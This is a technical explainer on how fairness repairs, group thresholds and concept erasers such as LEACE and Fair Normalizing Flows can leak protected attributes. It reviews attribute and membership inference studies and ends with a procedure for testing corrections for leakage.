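A publisher could instead release the number of HIV cases for each birth month, with random noise added. If birth months are public, changing one diagnosis changes one count by 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε satisfies ε-differential privacy. With ε = 1, the noise moves each count up or down by 1 on average, which hardly matters for a count in the thousands but makes a count of two patients almost useless.

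Even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the value of ε and everyone else's diagnosis, the release can change the odds that Andre has HIV by a factor of at most e^ε. A starting probability of 50% can rise to at most 73% with ε = 1 and 52.5% with ε = 0.1. The mutual information between the release and Andre's diagnosis, given everyone else's, is at most 1.44ε bits. The algorithm can therefore use the sensitive values, but the definition limits how much it can reveal about any one person's.

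Differential privacy does not prevent someone from learning about Andre through general patterns. If a study finds that most people in a job have a disease, readers may infer something about anyone in that job, including people who were not in the study. The protection is also weaker when people's values are linked. If an attacker knows that Andre and Kim must have the same diagnosis, the attacker's odds for that diagnosis can change by a factor of e^(2ε). With ε = 1, the probability can rise from 50% to 88%.

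Repeated releases also weaken the guarantee, but predictably, because their values of ε add up. Ten releases, each with ε = 0.1, are together 1-differentially private. The guarantee covers only the steps included in the analysis, so a publisher who looks at the diagnoses before deciding which groups to report could leak information through that choice.

Cohen notes that data holders who switch from k-anonymity also lose the one-to-one correspondence between published records and real people. Many users value k-anonymous tables for that correspondence.

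## Fairness methods that treat groups differently

Fairness methods are meant to stop decisions about loans, jobs or university places from favouring one group. Many do this by treating people differently according to a protected attribute Z, such as sex or race, and so can reveal a person's Z as a side effect.

### Mapping each group's values to a common distribution

One approach changes the data before anyone trains a model on it. In the method that Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, each person keeps their rank within their own group but receives the value at that rank in a common distribution:

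y′ = F_C⁻¹(F_z(y))

F_z(y) is the share of group z with a value of y or less, and F_C⁻¹(u) is the value at rank u in the common distribution. Feldman and colleagues set F_C⁻¹(u) to the median of the groups' values at rank u, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

They illustrate the method with invented exam scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The method maps both groups to a common distribution with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both move to 625. With a single feature, this is an optimal transport map like those in QLEACE.

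The repair is label-dependent because the analyst must know which group to rank each person in. If the scores vary continuously and the analyst knows both distributions exactly, a repaired score alone reveals nothing about a person's group, because it has the same distribution in both groups.

### Ties and partial repair

Real scores are rarely continuous. Suppose the exam is marked in steps of 10 and the analyst applies the bell-curve formulas anyway. A woman's score y becomes 0.75y + 62.5 and a man's becomes 1.5y − 125. The possible repaired scores are 7.5 points apart for women and 15 points apart for men. A woman who scored 560 now has 482.5, which no man can have because the nearest possible scores for men are 475 and 490. About half of the women can be identified this way.

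Yes/no features can leak even more. Suppose 30% of women and 50% of men hold a certificate, coded 1. A woman without one has rank 0.7 among women, and a man without one has rank 0.5 among men. At rank 0.7 the women's value is 0 and the men's is 1, so every woman without a certificate gets the midpoint, 0.5. At rank 0.5 both values are 0, so every man without one gets 0.

An analyst can prevent this by breaking ties at random, which spreads the women without a certificate evenly over ranks 0 to 0.7. In both groups, 50% of people then get 0, 20% get 0.5 and 30% get 1. But some people's values then depend on chance. In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues divided each group into the same number of ranked buckets and gave matching buckets the same value.

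Full repair can also make data much less useful. On a German credit dataset, it reduced a classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. On census data about income, it fell only from 74% to 72%. Feldman and colleagues therefore also offer a partial repair, which moves each value a fraction λ of the way:

y′ = (1 − λ)y + λF_C⁻¹(F_z(y))

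With λ = ½, the gap between women's and men's average exam scores shrinks from 150 to 75 points. If scores are continuous, the AUROC for telling women from men by their scores falls from 0.91 to 0.76, so the scores still partly reveal gender.

With scores in steps of 10, however, the half repair leaks more than the full one. A woman's score becomes 0.875y + 31.25 and a man's becomes 1.25y − 62.5. Women who had 450, 550 or 650 share their new scores with men who had 390, 460 or 530, but most other new scores occur in only one group, so the new score reveals the group of nearly nine in ten people.

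### Repairing one feature at a time

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature of a dataset separately, which leaves the relationships between features largely intact. Suppose two repaired features follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 among women and −0.5 among men. Neither feature alone reveals anything about a person's sex. But an attacker who guesses "woman" when both values are on the same side of their averages, and "man" otherwise, will be right two thirds of the time.

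The classifiers in the original experiments could not have detected this pattern, because two were linear and the third, naive Bayes, treats features as unrelated within each group. Feldman and colleagues note that a better classifier makes their test for bias more sensitive. Removing the pattern requires matching the groups' joint distributions. Some methods that train a separate encoder for each group aim to do this, with a proved bound on the leakage.

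The repaired dataset also keeps the original outcomes, which can reveal a person's group. Suppose an exam score perfectly reflects who is qualified, and that 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified. After the repair, men in the middle fifth of the common scale are qualified and women there are not, so anyone who sees both the repaired score and the outcome can identify the sex of everyone in that fifth. For the same reason, orthogonalisation made chest tubes easier to find when the attacker knew the diagnosis.

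### Different thresholds for different groups

Another approach leaves the data and the model alone and changes how a decision-maker uses the model's score. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) show how a lender could choose a separate threshold for each group to satisfy one of several definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of each group.
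- Equal opportunity: the lender approves the same share of each group among people who would repay.
- Equalised odds: the shares match among people who would repay and also among people who would default.

One threshold per group is usually not enough for equalised odds, which requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups. Hardt and colleagues solve this with randomisation. A group can have two thresholds, and the lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a fixed probability.

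"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested these rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The lender needs only each applicant's score and group to apply any of these rules.

In a hypothetical example of what such decisions can reveal, two groups are equal in size, and the lender approves group A at 60 and group B at 50.

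| Score | Share of group A | Share of group B | Decision for A | Decision for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 40% | 20% | Approved | Approved |
| 50 to 59 | 20% | 20% | Refused | Approved |
| Below 50 | 40% | 60% | Refused | Refused |

The lender approves 40% of each group, so the decision alone reveals nothing about an applicant's group. But 20% of applicants score between the two groups' thresholds, where the lender approves everyone in group B and refuses everyone in group A. Anyone who sees both the score and the decision for one of these applicants can tell which group they are in.

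| What the attacker sees | Best guess of group | Information about group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 50% | 0 bits |
| Score range only | 60% | 0.04 bits |
| Score range and decision | 70% | 0.24 bits |

Seeing the decision as well as the score reveals an average of 0.2 bits about an applicant's group, because it reveals one bit for the 20% of applicants between the thresholds and nothing for the rest. As in the coin-toss example, the output is harmless alone but informative when combined with the input. A credit bureau that knows people's scores and later sees who received a loan could work out the thresholds from a few applicants whose group it already knew, then infer the group of others between them.

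Randomisation reduces this leak but does not remove it. If the lender approved only half of group B's applicants between 50 and 59, an approval in that range would still identify group B. A refusal would leave a one-in-three chance that the applicant was in group B.

### Using the attribute only in training

Employers may not be free to use group thresholds. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) explain in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that US employment law forbids decisions explicitly based on protected characteristics, though the status of group-dependent algorithms is debated. Data repair faces a similar problem. Feldman and colleagues point to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had set aside a promotion test because of its racial impact.

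Some researchers therefore use the protected attribute to train a model but do not give it to the finished model as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a label-free model can still treat groups differently by using proxies, which are inputs correlated with the attribute.

If the inputs determine the group, so that Z = g(X), any rule f(X, Z) can be rewritten as f(X, g(X)). A flexible enough model can then reproduce group thresholds exactly without receiving Z. By the data processing inequality, the decision still reveals no more about the group than all the inputs together do. But an attacker who sees only a credit score and the decision could learn the group, just as in the threshold example, because the decision also reflects inputs the attacker has not seen.

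Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants to show what happens when a model's inputs only partly reveal an applicant's group. Past employers had hired on experience alone, and women averaged 5 years of experience while men averaged 11. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women nearly did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

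The researchers found a similar pattern in real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other inputs predicted gender only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59. When the researchers applied the fairness constraint, 43 applicants in the test set went from admission to rejection, including five women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants.

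Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for any given pair of approval rates, group thresholds are at least as accurate as a rule that cannot use the group. On the admissions data, the training-only method raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's. Thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. Keeping the attribute out of the finished model can therefore worsen the trade-off between accuracy and equal admission rates, and it can harm some of the people the method is meant to help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model could favour applicants in human-computer interaction over those in machine learning because more women have chosen the former.

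### Inferring the group from a model's output

The threshold example suggests that an attacker who sees only fair decisions should learn little. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested this in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*. Their attacker sees a model's output for a person, but not the person's data, and tries to infer race or sex. If the output is a yes/no decision and the approval rates are p₀ and p₁, the attacker's best possible balanced accuracy is

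½(1 + |p₁ − p₀|)

The attacker guesses that everyone approved belongs to the group with the higher approval rate and that everyone refused belongs to the other group. If a firm hires 40% of one group and 50% of another, the attacker scores 55%. Those rates are at the limit of the "80% rule" that US regulators use to detect discrimination. If the rates are equal, the attacker can do no better than chance.

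Models often release a numerical score along with a yes/no decision, and the score can reveal more. Without a fairness constraint, the attack inferred sex from these scores with a balanced accuracy of 68% on census data and 79% on face photographs. Aalmoes and colleagues then used adversarial debiasing, which trains the model to prevent a second network from inferring the group from its scores. This reduced the attack's balanced accuracy to about 50%, the level of random guessing. A method that enforced demographic parity on yes/no decisions also brought the attack close to guessing, but it reduced the model's accuracy by 15% on the census data.

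Equalised odds protects less well, because approval rates can still differ when outcomes do:

p₁ − p₀ = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in outcome rates)

In a dataset of criminal defendants that the researchers used, the reoffending rates of men and women differ by 27 percentage points. If a model flagged 70% of those who reoffended and 30% of the others, regardless of sex, the flagging rates for men and women would differ by 10.8 points. An attacker guessing sex from the flag would then have a balanced accuracy of 55.4%. All of this leakage would come from the link between sex and reoffending.

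*Dikaios* (2022) reports that the effect of fairness algorithms on attribute inference varies widely and unpredictably with the proportions of the groups in the data.

### Comparing a model before and after correction

An attacker may also have the output of an earlier, uncorrected model. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify face photographs, for example as smiling or not. In the training data, one gender outnumbered the other nine to one. They then trained fairer versions and measured how accurately an attacker could infer gender from the models' scores. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

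| Photographs | Original model | Fair model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| UTKFace | 66.0% | 57.0% | 77.3% |
| FairFace | 51.9% | 49.6% | 53.4% |

The fair model alone revealed less than the original on all three datasets. The reduction on CelebA is smaller than it looks, because an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 52.5% of the time. An attack using scores from both models was more accurate than one using the original model alone. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the fairness correction, which tends to lower scores in the majority group and raise them in the minority, so the change in a person's score indicates their group. Part of the gain may come from having two scores per person instead of one.

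An attacker could collect both scores by recording an online service's answers before and after an update. Tian and colleagues suggest publishing only the fair model's output, but this doesn't help if the original model has already been public. They also trained models with differential privacy (ε = 0.85), which reduced the two-model attack on CelebA from 75.2% to 57.3%.

A model with fair outputs can still encode the protected attribute in its internal features. An attacker who could read those features recovered gender from the fair CelebA model with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 83.4% from the original. A company that releases the model itself therefore reveals much more about the attribute than one that releases only the model's scores.

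An attack's average accuracy can also hide serious leaks. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), which is not specifically about fair models, shows that an attack can perform poorly on a dataset overall but very well on a few vulnerable groups. In the threshold example, the attacker is right 70% of the time overall but certain about everyone between the thresholds.

### Using knowledge that a model is fair

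A statement that a model is fair can itself help an attacker. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction*, considered an attacker who knows everything about the people in a training set except their protected attribute. The attack has two steps:

1. Train a model on similar people whose attribute is known, and use it to guess the attribute of everyone in the training set, with a confidence for each guess.
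2. Change the guesses as little as possible, starting with the least confident, until they agree with the known fairness of the target model.

Suppose the first step labels 100 people as women and 100 as men, and the target model approved 25 of those labelled women and 55 of those labelled men. An attacker who knows that the model approved equal shares of the real groups can infer that some labels are wrong. Relabelling the 25 least certain approved "men" as women brings both approval rates to 40%, with 50 of 125 women and 30 of 75 men approved. The reconstruction improves if most of those 25 people are women.

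Ferry and colleagues tested the attack on three census datasets with 45,222 to 135,924 records each. Some target models had group-specific thresholds, while others used the attribute only in training. The second step improved the attacker's reconstruction, even when the attacker had to estimate how fair the model was.

This does not show that fair models leak more than unfair ones. Ferry and colleagues note that the same procedure can use any known gap between the groups' approval rates. The extra information comes from knowing a statistic about the groups, so a company that published an unfair model's exact approval rates would give the attacker similar help.

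### Membership inference

Some of the evidence that fairness harms privacy concerns membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether someone's record was in the training data, rather than what their protected attribute is. This would matter if, for example, everyone in the data had a criminal record. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) trained neural networks on 2,500 simulated records and measured the attacker's accuracy separately for four subgroups. Enforcing equalised odds raised it from 61.8% to 69.2% for the smallest subgroup and changed it by less than one percentage point for the other three.

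The likely reason is memorisation. The smallest subgroup made up about 2% of the records, so the network had only about 25 examples of it to train on. The fairness constraint raised training accuracy on this subgroup from 50.1% to 78.8%, which the network could achieve more easily by memorising so few examples than by learning a general pattern.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA, where a fair model reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 59.8% to 53.2%. The two results may be compatible, because Tian and colleagues report an average over everyone. In Chang and Shokri's simulation, the average weighted by subgroup size rises only from 52.7% to 52.8%, so the harm to the smallest subgroup is barely visible in it.

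In distribution inference, the attacker wants to learn a property of the whole training set, such as its share of women. Aalmoes and colleagues cite earlier work in which group fairness made this easier, but *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model for fairness can make it harder. The paper also proves a bound on the attacker's success that depends on how closely the model satisfies equalised odds.

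## When a label-dependent correction is safe, and how to test it

A label-dependent correction can hide an attribute completely, as when it shifts two bell curves of the same shape onto each other, or reveal it completely, as when it shifts whole-number test scores. A proof can sometimes rule out a leak, or limit its size, before anyone runs an attack. Otherwise, the data holder has to look for a leak.

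### Using a predicted label

The data processing inequality covers any correction that takes only the record as input. It also covers a correction that uses a predicted label, as long as the prediction comes from the record alone. If g(X) is the predicted label, then T(X, g(X)) is a function of X, and

I(T(X, g(X)); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

Suppose the analyst with the test scores guesses each pupil's group from the score, A for 70 or more and B for less, then subtracts 0.7 from the scores of pupils guessed to be in A and adds 0.7 to the rest. Scores that were 70 or more now end in .3 and the others in .7. The decimals reveal only whether a pupil scored at least 70, which the original score also revealed, so an attacker guessing the pupil's group is still right 53% of the time. But because so many of the analyst's guesses are wrong, the correction shrinks the gap between the group averages only from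 1.4 points to about 1.3.

The prediction must not use anything outside the record. If a hospital guesses patients' sex from their first names and adjusts their scans based on those guesses, the adjusted scans can reveal information from the names. Random noise is harmless if it does not depend on Z. The guarantee also applies only to records that were not used to fit the correction, since LEACE can mark the records used to fit it.

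EleutherAI concludes from the inequality that LEACE "should be safe to use in any context". This claim is too strong for readers with limited computing power.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues measure what a particular kind of reader can extract. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f assigns a probability to every possible value of Z. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average loss that any of its members can achieve:

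H_V(Z | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Z | X)

Usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the reduction in loss that comes from seeing the record:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z) is the lowest loss among predictors in V that ignore the record. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it is zero for linearly guarded data if V contains only logistic regressions.

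A step that does not use group labels can still increase usable information. In the example with four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, diagonally opposite clusters belong to the same group. A logistic regression on the two coordinates predicts the group no better than chance. The product of the coordinates is positive for one group and negative for the other, so a logistic regression on the product is almost always right. Multiplying the coordinates therefore raises the information usable by logistic regression from zero to nearly one bit, without using the labels or increasing mutual information.

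LEACE cannot lower the best loss a linear predictor can reach, because LEACE is an affine map, and an affine predictor applied to its output is also an affine function of the original record. The same argument applies to feedforward networks whose first layer takes weighted sums of all the features, but it doesn't cover how quickly training finds the best network. It also doesn't apply to convolutional networks, whose first layer can take only local sums. One such network, ConvNeXt, learned classes slightly faster after the label-free ALF-QLEACE.

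A correction that makes the record independent of Z is safe whatever model is applied to the data, because usable information about Z is then zero for every model family.

### Sending every group to the same distribution

A label-dependent correction achieves independence if it gives every group the same distribution. Suppose that for some distribution Q, every value z and every set S of possible records,

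P(X′ ∈ S | Z = z) = Q(S)

Knowing the group then does not change the probabilities of any corrected record. This is the definition of independence, so I(X′; Z) = 0.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) gives an example with two features. One group forms two round clusters centred at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other forms two centred at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). Every cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so the sign of the second feature identifies the group 99.9% of the time. The outcome to predict is whether the two features have the same sign.

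The correction reverses both signs for everyone in the second group. This moves that group's clusters exactly onto the first group's, so an attacker can only guess someone's group. The outcome also becomes easier to predict, because the sign of the first feature is now enough in almost every case.

The correction doesn't need the true label here. A label-free version could reverse the signs of both features whenever the second is negative. Each record and its mirror image would then end up at the same point, so the two groups would again have identical distributions.

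The groups' distributions must match across whole records, not just on single features. If recipients will know the outcome Y, the distributions must also match within each value of Y. Otherwise, the data may have the conditional leakage found in the chest X-rays.

The condition is also about the true distributions, which analysts have to estimate. The shift estimated from noise made two groups equal in the fitting data but separated them almost completely in new data.

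### Total variation distance

When the match is approximate, the total variation distance between the groups' corrected distributions limits what an attacker can achieve. For distributions P₀ and P₁, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of records:

TV = maximum over S of |P₁(S) − P₀(S)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and an attacker guesses group 1 for every record in some set S and group 0 for the rest. The attacker's accuracy is

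½P₁(S) + ½(1 − P₀(S)) = ½ + ½(P₁(S) − P₀(S)) ≤ (1 + TV)/2

The best attacker reaches this limit by guessing the group in which the record is more probable. A similar argument shows that the AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2.

| Total variation distance | Best possible accuracy | Upper limit on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 |

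The limit holds for attackers with any amount of computing power. If a lender applies one rule to the corrected data without using the group, the groups' approval rates also cannot differ by more than the total variation distance. When the groups are unequal in size, ordinary accuracy can exceed the limit, because always guessing the larger group may already be right 90% of the time. The limit then applies to balanced accuracy.

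As with the lending thresholds, the average can be low even when some people's group can be identified with certainty. A distance of 0.1 could mean that one in ten members of each group has a value that never occurs in the other group, while the rest are indistinguishable.

Small distances also add up across features. The distance for the original test scores is 0.056, but an attacker who saw 100 independent scores in a record, each with the same gap between the groups, could identify the group about 76% of the time. The data holder therefore needs to estimate the distance for the whole record, which is hard with hundreds of features.

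### Fair Normalizing Flows

Balunović and colleagues designed a label-dependent method that makes this distance possible to calculate. It trains a separate encoder for each group. Each encoder is a normalizing flow, a neural network built from invertible steps whose effect on a probability density has an exact formula. If pₐ is the density of group a before the correction and fₐ is the group's encoder, the density afterwards is

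p′ₐ(x′) = pₐ(fₐ⁻¹(x′)) × |det ∂fₐ⁻¹/∂x′|

The determinant accounts for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes the space around the record. The strongest attacker finds the original that a corrected record would have had in each group, then uses the two densities to choose the more probable group. Training reduces the distance between the two corrected distributions while keeping the data useful for prediction. If the final distance is Δ, no attacker who sees only the corrected record can exceed an accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2.

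Adversarial training offers no such limit. It trains the encoder to defeat one family of attackers, and the best of those attackers gives only a lower bound on the distance. Adversarial training rarely brought recovery of the group down to 50% in 100 runs with different random seeds on the four-cluster example, whereas Fair Normalizing Flows did so reliably.

The guarantee assumes that the original densities are known. With real data, the analyst estimates them, and the guarantee then applies to the estimated distributions. The triangle inequality shows how much an error could matter. If e₀ and e₁ are the total variation distances between the true and estimated densities of the two groups before the correction, then

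true distance after correction ≤ Δ + e₀ + e₁

In the researchers' experiments on tabular data, the limits calculated from estimated densities held for the attackers they trained. But the calculation can fail badly, as it does for the test scores. Bell curves fitted to the two groups would coincide after the shift of 0.7, so Δ would be 0 and the calculated limit 50%, yet the decimals identify every pupil. The calculation fails because a smooth curve gives no probability to exact whole numbers, so e₀ and e₁ are both 1. Before relying on the limit, the data holder would need to check that the estimated densities reproduce rounding, repeated values and sharp edges.

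### Models trained before the correction

EleutherAI suggests, without a proof or experiment, that Oracle LEACE is best suited to frozen models, which take the corrected data as input but are not retrained on it.

The test scores show why such a model may reveal less. Suppose a school set a pass mark of 70 before the correction. The correction narrows the gap between the pass rates of groups A and B from about 5.6 percentage points to 1.6. A pass or fail result doesn't show the decimals in a student's score, so a pass reveals less about the student's group after the correction.

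However, a correction can also make a frozen rule's decisions more revealing. In the example with outliers, a rule that accepts anyone above 0 accepts 50% of group A and 52.5% of group B before the correction, but 60% of group A and 43% of group B after it, so its decisions reveal much more about the group. Freezing a model also offers no protection if someone trains a new classifier on its outputs or internal activations.

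Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested frozen classifiers after a different kind of correction, iterative null-space projection. This method trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, removes the direction the probe used, and repeats. It is label-free, so it cannot add information about the attribute, but it can still damage a model that uses the data.

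The damage begins when a probe for gender also uses signs of profession. This can happen if profession and gender are associated, even when the signs of gender alone would be perfectly accurate. Kumar and colleagues proved this for probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest records. Using profession can widen the margin when it helps separate those records by gender.

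Suppose each person has a profession score and a gender score, both either 1 or −1, and the probe gives profession a weight of 1 and gender a weight of 2. Projecting out the probe's direction turns the pair (1, 1) into (0.4, −0.2) and the pair (1, −1) into (1.2, −0.6). These two people had the same profession score before the correction but have different ones after it, so a frozen classifier that used only profession would start to treat them differently according to gender.

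The researchers built classifiers that did not use the attribute, then applied the projection without retraining them. One classifier detected number words in artificial sentences, and the attribute to remove was sentence length. Its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell sooner when length and number words were more strongly associated. When the two labels agreed for 80% of sentences, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds of projection. At that point, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the correction. An analyst who stopped there to preserve accuracy would have made the classifier depend on the attribute.

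On real sentence pairs, the task was to detect contradictions and the attribute was whether the pair contained negation words. Accuracy fell to chance whenever the two were associated. Adversarial removal also made an unbiased classifier use negation words. The proofs assume separate features for the task and the attribute, but these experiments did not.

### Label-free erasers for nonlinear attackers

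LEACE avoids injection but leaves nonlinear traces of the attribute. Newer erasers are designed to remove those too, and still apply the same function to every new record. Obliviator trains a neural network to reduce a measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when two variables are independent. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, it lowered nonlinear attackers' accuracy to close to that of always guessing the larger group. On embeddings from language models fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier methods left attackers 12 to 14 percentage points above that level.

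LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, instead projects embeddings onto fewer dimensions. The analyst sets how many, and the method chooses the projection that makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes a third method, a conditional autoencoder. An encoder compresses the embedding, and a decoder reconstructs it from the compressed version and the true attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the compressed version doesn't have to contain it. The data holder releases only the encoder's output, so the released data never depends on a new record's label.

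The next table compares them on biographies encoded by the language model BERT, with gender as the attribute and profession as the task. The first three rows are from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* and the others are from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. The two papers used different attackers, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.5% of the time.

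| Embeddings | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, fitted without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, fitted with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

All three hide gender well from the attackers tested, and the autoencoder keeps the most information about profession. A theorem also shows that if the decoder reconstructs every embedding perfectly and the encoder's output is independent of the attribute, no other independent output could preserve more of the original. The theorem assumes the attribute is unrelated to everything else in the embedding, which is unlikely for gender and profession. Training also does not guarantee that the encoder's output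 will be independent of the attribute.

Obliviator was also tested on tweets, with dialect standing in for race. The tests varied how strongly sentiment was associated with dialect in the fitting data. Erasing dialect reduced accuracy on sentiment more when that association was stronger.

Avitan and colleagues compared their method, MANCE, with others across 39 combinations of a language model and a concept. They allowed each method to lower accuracy on a separate concept by at most three percentage points. The strongest version of MANCE met this limit in 37 cases, and attackers' accuracy against it was on average within 0.1 points of what they would get by always guessing the larger group. Against LEACE, attackers scored about 19 points above that baseline. The comparison with Obliviator is less clear, because it meets the limit in all 39 cases in one table but in only 13 in another.

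The attackers were small neural networks with 128 hidden units, and MANCE edits embeddings to defeat the same kind of model. Xu and colleagues found that this kind of match can be misleading. On three datasets common in fairness research, representations trained to defeat one type of network usually revealed more to other types. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed test, not as guarantees.

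Language-model agents have also designed erasers. Some of these erasers did better than LEACE against nonlinear probes, with equally precise edits. None of these methods has a guarantee for real data like the one LEACE has against linear predictors, so a data holder who uses them still needs to run attacks.

### Testing a correction

A combined test can look for both residual and injected leakage:

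1. Delete the Z column and try to run the correction on new records. If it still runs, and no other input carries information about Z from outside the record, it cannot inject any.
2. Fit the correction on one set of people. Apply it to different people exactly as it will work in practice, using their labels if it needs them, and divide these people into one set for training attackers and another for scoring them.
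3. Train several types of attacker from scratch on the corrected training set, then measure their accuracy and AUROC on the scoring set.
4. Train the same attackers on the uncorrected versions of the same records, with as much tuning, and compare the results.
5. Repeat the comparison separately for each value of the task label, such as each diagnosis, and with any other information that recipients may have.
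6. Shuffle the original features across people, apply the correction to the shuffled features, and attack again.

The attackers should include types that the correction was not designed to defeat. A reasonable set is logistic regression, decision trees and, for images, large convolutional networks, trained long enough to find traces that are as slow to learn as those QLEACE leaves. The attackers also need the data at the precision at which the data holder will release it.

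The size of the scoring set limits how small a leak the test can detect. With groups of equal size and 2,400 scoring records, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Comparisons within a diagnosis need enough records for every combination of diagnosis and attribute. If an attacker's true accuracy is *a*, the total variation distance is at least 2*a* − 1, but a failed attack does not set an upper limit on that distance.

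| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Attacks improve after the correction and beat chance on shuffled features | The correction injects information about Z |
| Attacks improve, but not on shuffled features | If the correction uses Z, it may exploit the shapes of the distributions, which shuffling destroys; if not, it has made existing information easier to use |
| Attacks get worse but still beat chance | Some information survives, and the correction may have added some as well |
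| Attacks fail overall but succeed within a diagnosis | The data leaks Z to anyone who knows the diagnosis |
| Every attack fails | These attackers found no leak, but a stronger one might |

If a model trained earlier will run on the corrected data, the data holder should test that model as well. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting with a clean classifier, which does not use the attribute. An analyst can approximate one by training on people who all have the same value of Z, so that Z cannot help with the task. A good correction should not make such a classifier depend on the attribute.

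To measure that dependence, they look at people for whom the usual association between task and attribute does not hold, such as patients with a chest tube and no pneumothorax. A classifier that relies on the attribute will often be wrong about them. The spuriousness score compares its accuracy on these people with a clean classifier's:

score = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier)/(accuracy of a clean classifier)|

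If a clean classifier classifies 80% of these patients correctly and its accuracy falls to 60% after the correction, the score rises from 0 to 0.25. General damage to the data could also cause this fall, so the analyst should check whether accuracy has fallen as much for patients who fit the usual pattern.
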